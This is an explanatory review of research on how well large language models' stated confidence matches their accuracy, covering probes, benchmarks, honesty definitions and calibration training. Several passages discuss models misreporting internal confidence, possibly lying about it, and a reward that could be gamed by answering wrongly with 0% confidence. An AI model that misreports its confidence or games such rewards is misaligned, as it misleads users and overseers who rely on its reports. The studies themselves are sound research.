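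Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's accuracy and its stated confidence correspond to almost unrelated directions in its activations. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then fitted a linear formula (a "probe") to predict from the activations how often the model gets a question right. A second probe predicted the stated confidence. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. The cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

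Miao and Ungar therefore call overconfidence a "readout failure": the information about accuracy is there, but the model doesn't use it when it states a number. They then steered each stated confidence towards the first probe's estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5 7B. (They describe the improvement as four to seven times, but their own results range from 3.4 to 10.6 times.)

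Finding information about correctness inside a model doesn't show that the model can use it. Miao and Ungar extracted that information with an answer key, by training their probe on the models' actual accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues found signs of correctness throughout Gemma's activations, including in places where steering had no effect on the stated confidence.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a language model that raise its stated confidence. In two 3-billion-parameter models, they took wrong answers given with high confidence, substituted the right answers, and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. By comparing the two versions, they identified under 0.6% of the model's connections as the apparent source. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over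 low ones. Mostly the same components appeared across datasets, and they responded to the given answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

Damping ten of these components improved calibration greatly, but not always in a useful way. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and things, damping cut Llama 3.2 3B's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063. Stronger damping cut ECE to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. This combination suggests that the confidences had become less informative about which answers were right.

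All three teams could move the stated confidence by changing activations, and all three found it at least partly separate from the process that produces answers. They leave open how far it is a real judgment of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a default towards high numbers. Both could be true, because Zhao and colleagues selected confident errors, which show what pushes the number up but not what makes it vary from one answer to the next. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 would be impossible if its confidence were unrelated to correctness.

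Miao and Ungar's result is harder to reconcile with these findings. Their models rated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it, while Gemma rated an answer it could see, so the two studies may have measured different things. Model size is a less convincing explanation for the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, which Miao and Ungar also used.

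### When would overstating confidence be dishonest?

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that it gets right 60% of the time. There are three possible explanations:

- An error: the model has no better estimate than 95%.
- A misreport: the model has a better estimate but states a different one.
- A lie: the model states 95% in order to make someone believe it.

Xiong and colleagues can't distinguish between these three explanations, because ECE and AUROC compare stated confidence only with correctness, and all three would produce the same scores. Their sampling results do offer a hint, since agreement between GPT-3.5's answers predicted its arithmetic errors far better than its stated confidence did. But a model that writes one answer doesn't have access to the other four it might have written.

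Telling an error from a misreport requires a measure of what the model "believes". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose one. They call a response faithful if it is as decisive as the model's internal confidence warrants:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

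The sum runs over the n claims in the response. The decisiveness of a claim, dec(A), is the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. The internal confidence, conf(A), is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim.

Suppose a model gives a date of birth and then contradicts it in 8 of 20 further answers, so its internal confidence is 0.6. Stating the date without hedging has a decisiveness of 1 and gets a faithfulness score of 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% gets the maximum score of 1. The score doesn't depend on whether the date is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong date 20 times and states it without hedging also scores 1.

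Yona and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models on factual questions and scored how well the models' expressed confidence matched their internal confidence. The score is an average that gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that is always decisive gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised some scores, to as high as 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the hedges were only weakly related to internal confidence. By this measure, many of the models' confident statements misreported their internal confidence.

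This problem seems to persist in newer models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Training for reasoning did not by itself make them more faithful, and prompts meant to improve faithfulness didn't carry over to them. The study also estimated internal confidence in three ways and got different patterns of faithfulness from the same reasoning text. This is a problem for the idea of a misreport. If one method puts a model's internal confidence at 60% and another at 90%, a stated 90% is a misreport only by the first method.

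### Does honesty require calibration?

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining honesty in terms of results. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes honesty as a match between a model's confidence and its ability, usually measured by whether its answers are right. This definition is practical because an answer key is easier to agree on than a measure of belief, and because someone who acts on an inaccurate claim of 95% confidence is misled regardless of what happened inside the model.

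Defining honesty as calibration gives odd results. A model that always states its average accuracy would count as perfectly honest, but it would become dishonest if it gave the same number on a harder set of questions.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take the other side. They call it an "honest mistake" when a model is internally confident but wrong, and say only more knowledge can fix it. They compare trusting a model to trusting a doctor, who isn't expected to know everything but should distinguish a diagnosis from a guess. In their view, faithfulness is a realistic goal because it depends only on the model's internal state, while reliably identifying false answers may be beyond current models. They cite AUROCs of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for confidence signals on factual questions.

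This is closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty, since a person who is sincerely wrong hasn't lied. But a model that is honest in this sense can still be badly unreliable. In Ding's experiment, GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer, so stating it with full confidence would have been almost perfectly faithful.

The overconfidence that Xiong and colleagues found probably comes partly from wrong estimates and partly from models misreporting those estimates. The gap in base models between the probability of "true" and the stated percentage looks like a misreport, as does Miao and Ungar's result. But post-training also tripled the error in the probability of "true", so it damaged the estimate as well as the statement. The bias towards a model's own answers fits neither explanation neatly. The same model gives different confidences in the same answer depending on whose turn it appears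 in, so there may be no single estimate to report.

We lack evidence that models are lying when they overstate their confidence. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) in which training got models to confess to intentional safety violations but not to factual errors, which suggests that the models did not know about those errors. Reward models that favor high confidence could also produce systematic overstatement without any aim to deceive. To show that a model is lying, researchers would have to give it something to gain from being believed, and then find that its stated confidence rises while its internal confidence stays the same.

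## When can a stated confidence be relied on?

Whether a stated confidence is good enough depends on what someone does with it. Inaccurate probabilities can still usefully rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and a user with a record of past answers can often turn a good ranking into decent probabilities. Probabilities that are right on average but rank answers poorly can't be turned into a good ranking. Models released since Xiong and colleagues' study vary widely in both the accuracy of their probabilities and the quality of their rankings. Training can improve both, but it helps less on unfamiliar tasks.

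### Which decisions need calibration?

Suppose a system can answer a question or abstain. A right answer gains b, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining gains nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering pays off on average when pb > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. This rule works only if the stated confidence is calibrated, at least near the cut-off. A model that states 95% confidence on every question but gets only 80% right would answer them all and lose an average of one point per question (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

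A system that passes doubtful answers to a person only needs confidence scores that rank the answers well. If a reviewer has time for 50 answers in every 1,000, the system can send the 50 with the lowest confidence, even if the percentages themselves are inaccurate.

Estimating risk requires calibrated confidence, but the confidence doesn't have to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A company can estimate how many of 1,000 answers are wrong by adding up 1 − p, where p is the stated confidence in each answer. The total is right if average confidence equals accuracy, even if every answer has the same confidence.

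Rescaling on past data can repair calibration. For each stated confidence, the user looks up how often past answers with that confidence were right and uses that figure instead. But a rescaling that keeps the scores in order can't make them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For example, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer on GSM8K, so rescaling would give every answer the same new figure.

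### A useful ranking with bad probabilities

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model stated a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers later dropped 13 entries that were already solved, unclear or misstated, leaving 87.

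The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

These confidences are terrible as probabilities. Their Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time and nearly four times the 0.093 for stating 10.3% every time. But they ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine that were solved, while 17 picked at random would have included about two. A mathematician with a limited computing budget should start at the top of the model's list, but shouldn't expect most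 of those problems to be solved.

Even the ranking is uncertain. With nine successes and 78 failures, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. That calculation treats the problems as independent, but one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

The model also chose the problems, which probably made its overconfidence look worse. If its estimates are noisy, keeping only the problems it rates at 50% or more will keep many that it has overrated. A list from someone else might have produced a smaller gap. The study also has no evidence on problems the model rates below 50%.

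### Are newer models better?

Some models are much better at stating their confidence. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

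Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103 each. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

A model that knows most of the answers can easily beat the guessing score. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its own confidences improved on that by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so the same method would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's own confidences improved on that by about half. The volunteer's confidence was therefore arguably more informative than Gemini's, although their Brier scores are almost equal.

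Overconfidence is also no longer universal. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Its stated confidences covered the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, had the worst Brier score (0.367) and did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

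The spread of the scores matters when someone has to catch errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the models received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated an average of about 92% and got 89.4% right, and it stated less than 90% for 26 answers. A reviewer who checked every answer below 90% would have caught eight of Fable 5's 13 errors and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.

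These counts depend on the grading, because Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their phrasing, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In a harder condition, where the models had to find the relevant documents among many others, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

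There seem to be no published results yet on the stated confidence of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for recent models, but that measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. A model could guess every time and still be well calibrated, for example if it stated 20% confidence in answers that were right 20% of the time. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions, though its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

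### Does overconfidence grow with difficulty?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their main analyses in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and mostly underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people.

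Tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a task where only the difficulty varied. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

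Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does. This limits what rescaling can do. Subtracting the average gap of nine points from every stated confidence would leave the one-year guesses far too confident and make the 20-year guesses even more underconfident. A correction learned on easy questions can also fail on hard ones.

Stated confidence tracked difficulty much better for the five models in the study that developers market as reasoning models. Its correlation with the real probability averaged 0.94 for those five, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

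### Can training produce better confidence?

Two of the main training methods use the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when q = p, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

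Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, turned this into a fine-tuning method. Miao Xiong and Bryan Hooi, two authors of the original study, were part of the team. A model doesn't output a single number q but a probability for each number it might write, so the method averages the squared error over those numbers:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes confidence i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers wrongly and is 70% likely to write "90" and 30% likely to write "50" on a scale from 0 to 100, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. The method requires only a record of whether each answer was right, without an ideal confidence to train towards.

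Li and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They also tested the models on four datasets not used in training. The table shows the results before and after training, with averages for the four new datasets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
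| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Unlike rescaling, this training improved the ranking, and some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Calibration carried over less well. Llama's calibration error was three times as high on the new datasets as on HotpotQA.

The method can also help with models that users can't retrain. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.595 to 0.628.

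Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge. They subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². To maximize it, a model has to pick the answer most likely to be right and state the true probability that it is right. Without the first y, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%.

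After this training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six datasets outside the training data, its ECE was 0.21, which is much better than 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any, but still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. AUROC on those datasets rose from 0.54 before training to 0.68.

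Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Why does training fall short?

A model can't learn to use confidence levels that it never tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's tendency to state confidence level i in proportion to

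$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where πᵢ is how often the model states that level, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the model's current average reward. If a model states 20% once in 1,000 answers, the push towards 20% is multiplied by 0.001, however much better 20% would be.

Wang and colleagues report that training Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC. In their final tests, though, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.824 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, AUROC rose only from 0.657 to 0.694, and ECE was still 0.312.

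Their remedy is to fine-tune the model beforehand so that it uses the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then balance the training set so that every target value appears equally often. After this fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning reached an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.713 outside mathematics.

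A failed experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B also shows how much the low-confidence examples matter. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the target confidences were high. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

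Cacioli then removed the filter, a change outside the original plan, and AUROC reached 0.774. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, and answers at those levels were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time. Rescaling would easily fix that by reading 5% as 22% and 95% as 77%, but it wouldn't recover the accuracy, which was still 7.5 points lower than before training. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC was only 0.616.

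### What should a user check?

Because calibration carries over so poorly, anyone who plans to use a stated confidence should test it on questions from the actual task, with the same prompt and documents, and test it again when the model or the mix of questions changes. The sample also needs enough errors. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about ten errors in 200 answers, which leaves its AUROC about as uncertain as the one for the conjectures.

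The test should report both ECE and AUROC, and compare the Brier score with that of a constant equal to the model's accuracy.

It helps to plot the confidence scores before choosing a cut-off. If nearly every answer scores above 90%, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, a cut-off will do little to separate them, and rescaling won't help much. If the scores are spread out but don't match the model's accuracy, rescaling may be enough.

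A calibrated confidence of 60% prevents an error only if the reader treats it differently from 95%. Michael and colleagues warn that many users rely on models "heavily and unquestioningly". The studies above score the percentages but not the decisions of the people who read them, so how people use the percentages needs a separate test.

When an error would be serious, it makes sense to sample several answers and combine their agreement with the stated confidence. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement can't replace checking the answer. For work that someone has to sign, Sánchez recommends tracing each claim to a document that another person can open and verify.
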